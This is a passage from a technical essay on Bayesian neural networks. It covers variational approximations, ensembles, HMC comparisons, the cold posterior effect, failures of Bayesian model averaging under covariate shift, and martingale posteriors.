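Variational inference replaces integration with optimisation. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ that minimises the expected log loss on the training labels plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})$. Variational inference minimises the same objective over only a convenient family of distributions, which is equivalent to finding the member with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$. The usual choice is the mean-field family, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. The optimisation fits a mean and a variance for each weight, and the forecaster predicts by sampling weights from these Gaussians.

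Like the reversed divergence between predictions, this divergence penalizes the approximation only lightly for missing regions of the posterior, so the approximation tends to settle on one peak and understate the variance of the weights. In June 2026, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues showed in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that its predictions can nevertheless be underconfident at inputs like the training data. Many researchers had concluded from the understated weight variance that the predictions must be overconfident.

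A regression with two weights illustrates their result. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, both 1 in half of the ten training examples and both $-1$ in the rest. The noise variance and both prior variances are 1.

| Variance of | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| The regression function at $(1,1)$ | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The regression function at $(1,-1)$ | 2.00 | 0.18 |

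The data determine the sum of the two weights fairly well but provide no information about their difference. In the exact posterior, one weight can be high only if the other is low. The mean-field family cannot express this dependence, so its approximation makes each weight too certain but their sum too uncertain. Predictions for inputs like the training data depend on the sum, so they are too uncertain as well.

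Odgers and colleagues prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact variance in every Bayesian linear regression with known noise and the same independent Gaussian prior on each weight. They also show that the ratio of the two variances averages exactly 1 over the principal directions of the posterior (the ratios are 1.91 and 0.09 in the example). With many weights, the mean-field variance can be too small in most directions and far too large in the few that matter. If the example had 1,000 equal inputs instead of two, and each weight had a prior variance of 1/1000, the function at a training input would have a prior variance of 1. Ten examples should reduce this to 0.09, but the mean-field variance would still be 0.99.

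The mean-field approximation at least gets the mean right in linear regression, but in wide networks it can get the mean wrong too, because the KL term grows with the number of weights while the data stay the same. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, analyse this for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. For 100 examples with noise variance 1, a mean squared input of 1 and a least-squares slope of 1, their formula implies that the best mean-field approximation predicts a slope of zero for any network with more than 10,000 hidden units, while the exact posterior for a very wide network predicts 0.99. They cite a 2022 proof by Coker and colleagues that a class of nonlinear networks shows the same collapse to the prior as the width grows.

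### Ensembles of separately trained networks

To build a deep ensemble, one trains the same network several times in the ordinary way, from different random starting weights, and averages the predictions. Each member can end up at a different peak of the posterior, so the ensemble can cover several peaks, unlike a single Gaussian. But all members count equally in the average, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one, and the method ignores the spread around each peak. Adding members therefore makes the average less random but does not make it converge to the posterior predictive. In linear regression, where the posterior has only one peak, all members reach the same weights if trained to convergence, and the ensemble's prediction is a plug-in prediction.

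These less computationally demanding methods are not guaranteed to behave like a single joint distribution. In 2025, *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* tested variational inference, the Laplace approximation, stochastic-gradient sampling and the related method SWAG on simulated regressions and image classification. Their updates were inconsistent and lost information from old data when new data arrived in stages. These failures matter to anyone who uses such a network to choose what to observe next.

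### Predictions compared with a long HMC run

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used HMC to get a reference for methods that need less computation. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a 20-layer network called ResNet-20. They ran three chains on 40,960 training images and kept 720 samples. This took 512 specialised processors and as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

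| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

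The distance is the total variation distance averaged over test images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows how much the reference chains differ from each other.

HMC had lower log loss than the other methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and on film reviews, and usually on five small regression data sets. Averaging clearly helped, because individual HMC samples were often badly overconfident while their average was well calibrated. For some test images, some samples gave the true label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0.

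The table also shows that good predictions are weak evidence of a good posterior. Langevin sampling came within 0.3 percentage points of HMC's accuracy but gave a different label for 8.5% of the images. The ensemble, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, was about as close to HMC as Langevin sampling, and closer than variational inference. Even the HMC chains had not fully converged. Some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains, although about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between chains. Conversely, an exact posterior can predict badly when the model is wrong, as with the normal model for two groups of labels.

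### Sharpened posteriors that predicted better

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that accurate posteriors seemed to make neural networks worse. They varied a temperature $T$ in

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a posterior with $T$ below 1 is called cold. At $T = 0.1$, each training example counts ten times and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its usual variance. As $T$ approaches 0, the posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate.

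The first test used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and an average over 27 sampled networks. Ordinary SGD training reached 92.2% accuracy. The average at $T = 1$ did worse than this single network on both accuracy and log loss. Cooling the posterior below $T = 0.1$ improved both, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat the single network. In the second test, a CNN-LSTM text network learned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative from 20,000 examples. At $T = 1$ it reached 81% accuracy and a log loss of 0.45, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

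They also searched earlier papers and found that many successful Bayesian networks had used cold posteriors, though the papers gave this little emphasis. In one case, the temperature came from a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

The exact posterior predicts best on average when the model and prior are right, so Wenzel and colleagues looked for a fault in the sampling, the likelihood or the prior. They checked the sampler with two new diagnostics and compared it with HMC on small networks, using data simulated from the model. The samplers agreed, and $T = 1$ gave the best predictions. Changing the batch size on the real data did not remove the effect. They considered the sampling accurate enough and suspected the prior, but had no simple fix.

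### The effect without data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues found no need for a cold posterior in their HMC runs. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried. A single chain reached 86.6% accuracy and a log loss of 0.31.

To find out why the earlier results were so different, they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 and switched off one technique at a time. One was data augmentation, which randomly flips or shifts the training images so that the network sees many variants of each. Another was batch normalization, which rescales quantities inside the network using their averages over the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. They replaced it with filter response normalization, which treats each image separately.

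| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Log loss, $T=1$ | Log loss, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation, but lowered it without augmentation, whichever normalization they used. They concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of augmentation.

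This is strong evidence for CIFAR-10, but it does not make the ordinary posterior the best practical choice there. The HMC study compared methods without augmentation, and its accuracy of 89.6% is below the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got from one ordinary network with augmentation. The comparison is rough because the training sets and network details differed a little, but someone who wanted the most accurate classifier would still have kept the augmentation.

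### Explanations and the evidence for them

Augmentation could cause the effect by making the sampler undercount evidence. A sampler that sees a random variant of each image at every visit uses, on average, the mean log probability over the variants, so all the variants of an image together count as one example. If the variants were independent examples, the sampler should add their log probabilities instead. They are not independent, so the right count lies between one and the number of variants, and a temperature below 1 moves the posterior in the right direction. But Seth Nabarro and colleagues built models in 2022 that gave augmentation a proper likelihood, and the effect persisted. Undercounting therefore can't be the whole explanation, even though removing augmentation removed the effect in the experiment above.

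Laurence Aitchison (a different person from the John Aitchison of the 1975 theorem) proposed that the likelihood is wrong because people curate image collections. Suppose three annotators label each image independently, and the collectors keep an image only if all three agree. If each annotator chooses label $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x,\theta)$, all three choose it with probability

$$p(y \mid x,\theta)^3.$$

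One recorded label then provides as much evidence as three, so the likelihood should be raised to the third power, as in a posterior with a cold likelihood. A full treatment must also account for the images the collectors discarded. The argument is sound where collectors work this way, but it does not easily explain the last two rows of the table. CIFAR-10 has the same curated labels with or without augmentation, so if curation were the main cause, cooling should have helped in both cases.

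Another proposal is that cold posteriors help when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training labels too loosely. Raise only the likelihood to a power $\lambda$, and let $\mathrm{E}_\lambda$ and $\mathrm{Var}_\lambda$ be the mean and variance under the resulting posterior. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{E}_\lambda[\log p(D \mid \theta)] = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda[\log p(D \mid \theta)] \ge 0.$$

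Sharpening thus always improves the average fit of the sampled networks to the training labels. Its effect on predictions for new labels depends on whether the fit was too loose to begin with. Yijie Zhang and colleagues developed this account in 2024. It is consistent with the table, since augmentation gives the network more to fit. But a poor prior, a wrong likelihood or an inaccurate approximation can each cause underfitting, so the account explains when cooling helps but not what caused the underfitting.

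The evidence on whether poor priors cause the cold posterior effect is mixed. Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from their standard normal prior and found that a typical one assigned almost all images to the same few classes, which is implausible for photographs. But on CIFAR-10 the effect remained at every prior variance they tried. Izmailov and colleagues got good results at $T = 1$ with Gaussian priors. On the film reviews, they tried three differently shaped priors and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that better priors could reduce the effect.

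The effect also appears without augmentation. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action. In four simple video games, lower temperatures gave higher scores. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian prior implies, and a heavier-tailed prior improved performance. Statistical tests also rejected the normal distribution that the likelihood assumed for prediction errors. The Gaussian prior and the normal likelihood therefore both look wrong, though trained weights are only indirect evidence about a prior because they also reflect the data and the training method. Deep Q-learning also generates some of its training labels from the network's current estimates, so the optimality result for a fixed model does not directly apply.

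Inexact sampling can produce a cold posterior effect even when the model is right. In the Langevin example, a step size of 1 inflated the variance from 1 to 1.33, and setting $T = 0.75$ would restore it to exactly 1. The film reviews are the best candidate for this explanation, since they were not augmented. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the earlier code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy and a log loss of 0.35 at $T = 1$, much better than the published 81% and 0.45. Their own HMC run did slightly better than that, but it used a much narrower prior, with a variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so the comparison doesn't separate better sampling from a better prior. Cooling makes the two harder to separate because it narrows the prior as well as sharpening the likelihood.

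### Recent work on approximation and temperature

Arbel, Pitas and colleagues reviewed these explanations in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023; published in *Statistical Science* in May 2026) and considered the effect not fully explained. That still seems right, since no single cause fits all the experiments. Augmentation accounts for most of the original CIFAR-10 result, but the reinforcement-learning result needs another explanation.

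The 2026 work on mean-field variational inference adds a cause that doesn't require a fault in the model. In the regression with two equal inputs, the approximation overstated the variance at $(1,1)$ by a factor of 1.91. Odgers and colleagues show that, for linear regression, a cold posterior multiplies the mean-field variances by $T$ and leaves the means unchanged, so $T = 0.52$ exactly corrects the prediction at $(1,1)$. At $(1,-1)$, however, the approximation understated the variance, and the correct temperature would be 11. Tuning the temperature on data like the training data can therefore make predictions for other inputs more overconfident.

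Many practical methods sharpen only the likelihood and leave the prior unchanged. In October 2026, Zhang and Randrianarisoa studied how cold the likelihood must be to correct the mean-field approximation in a wide linear network. They found that, for width $M$, the temperature must scale as $1/\sqrt M$ to recover the mean and as $1/M$ to recover the variance, so no temperature schedule for the likelihood alone recovers both.

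We can apply their equations to the earlier dataset of 100 examples, which has a least-squares slope of 1. For a network with a million hidden units, a temperature of about one thousandth gives the correct slope of 0.99, but the variance due to the weights is about 85 times too large. A temperature of about one millionth gives the correct variance and a slope of 1.00. The lower temperature is good enough here because, with so much data, the least-squares slope is almost the same as the posterior mean. If there were only as many examples as inputs, with uncorrelated inputs and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior mean would be half the least-squares estimate, and the temperature that corrects the variance would give a predicted mean twice as large as it should be.

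## Test inputs unlike the training inputs

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients aged 40 to 60 and uses it for patients aged 75. This is covariate shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) defines it as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same.

In theory, covariate shift should do no harm if the model is well-specified. The posterior predictive is a separate distribution for each test input, and each has the best expected score under the model, however often that input occurs. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) note in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that the posterior also needs no correction if the parameter and the inputs are independent under the prior. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing the Separability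 Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that if the prior links the two, the effect of the test inputs on predictions vanishes as the posterior concentrates. In linear regression, the predictive variance also grows as the test input moves away from the data, so the forecaster can see that the prediction is less certain.

However, the expected score that the posterior predictive optimizes is an average over the forecaster's own prior. Near the training inputs, the data usually outweigh the prior. Where the data provide no information about the output, the posterior predictive equals the prior predictive, so it is only as good as the prior.

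Whether uncertainty grows away from the training data also depends on the prior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a model with only two possible functions, which disagree at every input. Data from a narrow range can rule one out, leaving no uncertainty about the function even at inputs far from the data. They also fitted Gaussian processes to data with a repeating pattern. A covariance function that assumes repetition had a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out data, against 0.029 for the squared exponential, but its uncertainty stayed low far from the data. This low uncertainty is justified if the pattern continues there, but the data cannot show whether it does.

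### Where the Bayesian average did worse

In the HMC study of CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues also tested their networks on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. HMC was the worst of five methods on these photographs, and at high intensities even a single network trained by SGD beat it. The Bayesian average beat a MAP estimate by over five percentage points on ordinary images. But on the most heavily pixelated images, in which people could still easily recognise the objects, it got 44% right and the MAP estimate got 69%.

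Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They trained two kinds of network, both small enough for many HMC runs, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One was fully connected, with a separate weight from each pixel to each unit of the first layer. The other was convolutional, applying the same small filters all over the image. They used no data augmentation, and compared HMC with a single MAP estimate and an ensemble of ten. The test images included corrupted versions of both collections, photographs of house numbers for the MNIST networks, and photographs from another collection for the CIFAR-10 networks.

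The Bayesian average did about as well as the other methods on ordinary digits, but it was less accurate than the ensemble on most types of corruption, and often less accurate than the single MAP estimate. On house numbers, the convolutional network's Bayesian average was nearly 20 points behind both. With one of the priors tested, it was no more accurate than guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. The Bayesian average did best on digits that had been shifted, rotated or stretched. The table gives the fully connected network's accuracy under each method, including mean-field variational inference.

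| Test digits | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found the same pattern in a new sampler whose predictions on ordinary CIFAR-10 images resemble those of HMC. The sampler was competitive with other methods under mild corruption but much worse under heavy corruption, and an ensemble beat it at every intensity.

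### Pixels that are always black

In MNIST, some pixels near the edge have value 0 in every training image. In a fully connected network, each weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by 0, so it has no effect on the probability of any training label. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The weight is then a random draw from the prior in each HMC sample, while in the MAP estimate it has the value with the highest prior density, which is 0 for the usual Gaussian prior.

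This does not affect predictions while the pixel stays black. If noise brightens the pixel at test time, the MAP estimate still gives it zero weight, but every sampled network multiplies the new value by a random weight and passes the result to the next layer.

This can change the predicted class, for example in a network with one hidden unit whose input is $h = x_1 + \sum_j w_j d_j$. Here $x_1$ is 1 for images of the first class and $-1$ for images of the second, and $d_1,\dots,d_{100}$ are pixels that were always black in training. The log odds of the first class are $4\max(0,h) - 1$. Suppose the training data determine every parameter except the weights $w_j$, which have standard normal priors. When the pixels $d_j$ are black, as in training, the network gives the first class a probability of 0.95 if $x_1 = 1$ and 0.27 if $x_1 = -1$, so it separates the classes.

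Now let all 100 pixels take the value 1. The MAP predictions stay at 0.95 and 0.27. In the posterior samples, the random weights add a term with standard deviation 10 to $h$, which largely hides the effect of $x_1$. Averaging over the samples gives the first class probabilities of 0.65 and 0.59, so the forecaster assigns every image to the first class.

This effect depends on the network's nonlinearity. In linear regression, random weights with mean zero don't affect the predicted mean, and in two-class logistic regression with a symmetric posterior for the log odds, they don't change which class is more probable. In the small network, $\max(0,h)$ sets negative values to zero but keeps positive ones, so the random terms no longer average to zero.

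### Linear dependencies among inputs

Black pixels would be easy to delete, but Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that every training input satisfies some linear equation,

$$c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_m x_m = c_0,$$

and that the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. The corresponding combination of weights and bias, $c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_m w_m - c_0 b$, then keeps its prior distribution for every unit in the first layer, and the MAP estimate sets it to 0. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data determine the sum of their weights at most, and never the difference. A test image in which the two pixels differ exposes the undetermined part.

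"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" tests this on MNIST, using the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights closely followed the prior and the MAP weights were close to 0. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions of least variation greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected that of the MAP estimate. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust to noise.

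For a convolutional network, the dependencies that matter are those within the small patches its filters cover. This explains why noise does so much harm and shifting a digit does so little, since a shifted digit consists of the same patches. It also suggests that the Bayesian average should do poorly when training data are scarce, because a small sample satisfies many linear equations by chance. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 66.4% for the MAP estimate. With 1,000, both classified about 90% correctly.

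Less exact methods partly avoid the problem. An ensemble averages several MAP estimates, each with these combinations of weights near 0. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it generally cannot leave one combination at its prior while fixing the others. It can do so for a pixel that is always black, and then it has the same weakness as HMC. Izmailov and colleagues had already suggested that good results on corrupted images may indicate a poor approximation to the posterior.

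### Priors that ignore unused directions

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to change the prior for the first layer. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, their EmpCov prior for the weights into each unit is

$$\mathcal N(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. In the small network above, setting $\epsilon = 0.0001$ would reduce the standard deviation of the disturbance from 10 to 0.1. The prior uses the training inputs but no labels, so it does not count the evidence in the labels twice.

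The EmpCov prior consistently improved the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made them competitive with ensembles. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3% but did little for brightness and fog, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights, so a second prior keeps this sum near 0. With it, the Bayesian average matched or beat the MAP estimate on all but two of the digit corruptions. Neither prior works in every case, and the average with EmpCov was still worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did not solve the problem, and cold posteriors helped mainly with noise.

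### Is the prior to blame?

In defence of Bayesian prediction, these networks did what their priors implied. Under the standard prior, an edge pixel is as likely to matter as one in the centre, and its effect could go either way. If that were true, the average would be the better prediction. If the 100 weights in the small network really had been drawn from the prior, then with the pixels lit and $x_1 = -1$, the MAP prediction of 0.27 would have an expected log loss 0.23 nats higher than that of the average. If the pixels are irrelevant, the average is worse by 0.21 nats. A grey speck in the corner does not turn a 7 into a 2, so the prior was wrong, and the MAP estimate did well because its default value of 0 for those pixels' weights happened to be right. In the drug study, where patients had taken both drugs or neither, relying on a single guess about the undetermined direction was the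 worse mistake. D'Angelo and Henning likewise argue that a prior has to specify how to generalise where the data do not determine it.

The case against Bayesian prediction is that this defence requires forecasters to know what a prior over a million weights implies for images they have not thought of, which few people can say. More data of the same kind will not help, because it leaves the same combinations of weights undetermined, and scores on ordinary test images do not reveal the problem. Izmailov and colleagues add that a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to near-ignorance about an image that is still clearly recognisable. Their results are less one-sided on log score than on accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small network's Bayesian average had a better log score than the MAP estimate on average, but under heavy corruption its log score was much worse than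 the ensemble's.

In a large network, the posterior distribution of each weight can stay close to its prior. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show this for a network that represents a single slope as a sum of $M$ products of two weights. Even if the data fix the slope exactly, each weight's posterior variance differs from its prior variance by only about $1/M^2$. They call this prior conformity and find it in more realistic networks too. It is harmless when the data still determine the predictions, as they do here by fixing the slope. It becomes a problem when a new kind of input makes the prediction depend on a combination of weights that the training data did not determine.

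The optimality theorem still holds, so I would not call the result a failure of averaging itself. But it removes a common reason for using Bayesian networks, the belief that averaging alone makes predictions safe on unfamiliar inputs.

### Letting the test input change the prior

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, propose a prior that depends on the test input as well as the training inputs. They argue that in the classical model a new input doesn't alter the posterior and so cannot affect the predictive uncertainty. The second half of this is too strong, since the linear regression variance depends on $x^*$ even though the posterior does not. For two classes, their prior is

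$$p(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n,x^*) \propto \prod_{x \in \{x_1,\dots,x_n,x^*\}} p(y{=}0 \mid x,\theta)\; p(y{=}1 \mid x,\theta).$$

A forecaster with a flat prior would get this result from two imaginary examples at every input, one with each label. The imaginary pair at $x^*$ pulls the prediction there towards 1/2. Because the prior changes with each test input, the predictions for different inputs generally do not fit one joint distribution.

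Their method approximates the resulting posterior and also trains on resampled data that imitate shifts. It had the highest accuracy of four methods on three kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on three tasks with photographs of faces. The comparison did not include HMC or ensembles. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a tenth of the training images were also corrupted, so the networks had trained on some examples of the corruption they were tested on.

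### When the model is wrong or the relation changes

If no parameter value is true, covariate shift causes a different problem, because the best-fitting value depends on which inputs are common. Suppose the label is $x^2$ plus noise and the model is a line through the origin. With training inputs 1 and 2 in equal numbers, the fitted slope converges to 1.8. If nearly all test inputs are 2, the best slope is close to 2. The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's log-likelihood by how much more common its input is in the test data than in the training data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that ordinary maximum likelihood needs no such correction when the model is well-specified.

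A few very large weights can make the weighted estimate unstable. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, therefore raise the weights to various powers between 0 and 1 and average the resulting regressions. In large samples, their average does as well as the best average of these regressions, even if the model is wrong. Weighting cannot help with the black pixels, because no training image has them lit.

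Sometimes the training data support two explanations that make different predictions only on the test inputs. Izmailov and colleagues altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels revealed the digit, then tested on images without this clue. Averaging helped the convolutional network, which got 64% right with HMC and 49% with the MAP estimate, though an ensemble got 73%. The EmpCov prior did not help, because it allows large weights on pixels that vary a lot in the training images, as the revealing pixels do.

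A change in the relation between input and label is worse, because it can leave the inputs looking ordinary. Suppose a clinic has learned from 100,000 patients that its blood test detects 90% of cases, and then the supplier changes the kit to one that detects 50%. The posterior predictive will still use a detection rate of 90%, with almost no uncertainty about it. Every parameter value in the model describes one fixed relation, so averaging over them doesn't allow for a change in that relation. The clinic could add parameters for how often kits change and by how much, and past changes would be evidence about them. If the data contained no past changes, the allowance for a new kit would come entirely from the prior.

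## Learning the predictive distribution without computing a posterior

A forecaster can also reach a posterior predictive by starting from the predictions themselves. For every possible record of past observations, the forecaster states a distribution for the next one, and the product rule combines these into a joint distribution for the whole sequence:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1)\cdots p(y_N \mid y_1,\dots,y_{N-1}).$$

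A forecaster can specify a rule for predicting the next observation directly, without a parameter or prior. Fortini and Petrone call this approach predictive modeling. If the rule makes an infinite sequence of observations exchangeable, then by de Finetti's theorem it is the posterior predictive of some model and prior, even if the forecaster never wrote them down.

### Which rules imply a model

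Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for exchangeability. After any set of past observations, the prediction must not depend on their order, and swapping the next two observations must leave their joint probability unchanged.

Laplace's rule of succession meets both. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which depends only on the counts. For the next two flips,

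$$\underbrace{\frac{h+1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{t+1}{n+3}}_{\text{heads, then tails}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{t+1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{h+1}{n+3}}_{\text{tails, then heads}} .$$

The rule therefore comes from a uniform prior. In 1979, Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker proved more generally that if the flips are exchangeable and the predicted probability is always a linear function of the observed frequency, the prior must be a beta distribution. A forecaster who always adds fixed numbers of imaginary heads and tails to the record is thus implicitly using a beta prior.

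No prior produces the maximum-likelihood plug-in rule when the observations are normal with an unknown mean and variance 1. The rule predicts the next observation with variance 1, centred on the average so far. That observation will then move the average, so given only the first $n$ observations, the one after it has variance $1 + 1/(n+1)^2$. After a single observation, the two variances are 1 and 1.25, but in an exchangeable sequence they would be equal. The flat-prior predictive satisfies this condition, and after one observation it gives both of the next two a variance of 2.

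For coin flips, however, the plug-in rule does pass the exchangeability test, provided that the forecaster has seen at least one flip and updates after each new one. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails in $n$ flips, it gives heads then tails the same probability as tails then heads, $ht/(n(n+1))$. Yet after three heads and no tails, it assigns probability 1 to every future flip being heads. A rule can therefore satisfy exchangeability, which makes its predictions consistent with one another, and still predict badly.

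### Parameter uncertainty from simulated data

In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the predictions converge to the same limit as the observed frequencies, so someone who had seen the whole sequence would have no uncertainty about the parameter. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) concludes that uncertainty about a parameter comes from observations not yet made, and that a forecaster can measure it by simulating them.

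Their procedure, predictive resampling, draws the next observation from the prediction rule, adds it to the data, updates the rule, and repeats this until the quantity of interest stabilizes. Each run gives one value of the parameter, and many runs give a distribution. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that if the rule is a posterior predictive, this distribution is the ordinary posterior. For example, under Laplace's rule after three heads, the long-run frequency of heads has density $4\theta^3$ across runs. Fong and colleagues tested ten observations from a normal distribution, with a standard normal prior on its mean. The posterior has mean 1.84 and variance 1/11, and after 1,000 simulated observations per run, the spread of the estimates was very close to this posterior.

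The flat-prior predictive for a normal mean shows where the uncertainty comes from. When there are $k$ observations, the next one moves the average by an amount with variance $(1+1/k)/(k+1)^2 = 1/(k(k+1))$. Adding up all future movements after $n$ observations gives

$$\sum_{k=n}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac1n,$$

which is exactly the posterior variance. If the simulation uses the plug-in rule instead, the movements after ten observations add up to 0.095, compared with 0.1 for the posterior. Most of the uncertainty about the mean thus comes from updating after each simulated observation, and very little from the extra width of each prediction.

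Fong and colleagues then allow prediction rules that don't come from a prior. They require only that the predictions converge and that simulation add no bias, so that the expected limit equals the current prediction. Both conditions hold if the predictions form a martingale, meaning that the next prediction, averaged over what the next observation might be, equals the current one. They call the resulting distribution of the parameter a martingale posterior. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists later versions for quantile regression, time series and mixture models.

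The martingale condition is weaker than exchangeability and allows the order of the data to matter. Fortini and Petrone explain that such sequences become exchangeable only in the limit. For example, suppose a forecaster's new probability of heads is always 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the latest flip was heads. These predictions form a martingale, so the forecaster must expect them to converge, which can happen only if the flips stop varying. The rule therefore commits the forecaster to believing that the coin will eventually always land the same way, which few people who smooth their forecasts like this would accept.

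The simplest martingale posterior draws each new observation at random from those already in the data, which gives the Bayesian bootstrap (1981). If the data are three heads, every simulated flip is heads and the uncertainty is zero. With continuous data, the rule also gives probability zero to any value not yet seen, so Fong and colleagues develop smoother rules. Even without a prior, a forecaster must decide how much probability to give to outcomes not yet observed.

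Fortini and Petrone also give a large-sample shortcut that avoids simulation. If $\Delta_m$ is the change in a predicted probability caused by the $m$th observation, the variance of the limit is approximately

$$\frac1n \cdot \frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n m^2\Delta_m^2 .$$

For Laplace's rule and a coin with heads probability $\theta$, the variance given by this formula approaches the usual $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. The formula can give an uncertainty for a prediction algorithm that has no explicit model. But small changes in the predictions may also mean that the algorithm learns too little. For example, a rule that never changes its prediction has zero variance by this formula.

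### What the expected next value leaves open

Polson and Zantedeschi object that the martingale condition does not determine predictions several steps ahead. Before any coin flips, a uniform prior and a Beta(2,2) prior, which favours fairer coins, both give heads a probability of 1/2. But the probability of two tails in a row is 1/3 under the uniform prior and 3/10 under the Beta(2,2) prior.

By their theorem, a martingale posterior determines the probability of every run of flips exactly when it determines the whole distribution of the limiting frequency. For a coin, this is equivalent to fixing all the moments of that distribution, not just the mean.

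The objection is correct about the condition by itself, but it is weaker against predictive resampling, which requires a complete rule, including what the forecaster would predict after each simulated flip. The product rule then fixes every joint probability. In the example, a first tail raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3 under the uniform prior and to 3/5 under Beta(2,2), so the probability of two tails is 1/3 and 3/10 respectively, as required. Polson and Zantedeschi acknowledge that many practical versions do specify the full distribution. Their result matters when a forecaster gives only the current prediction and the assurance that it will not change on average.

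### Training a network on simulated data sets

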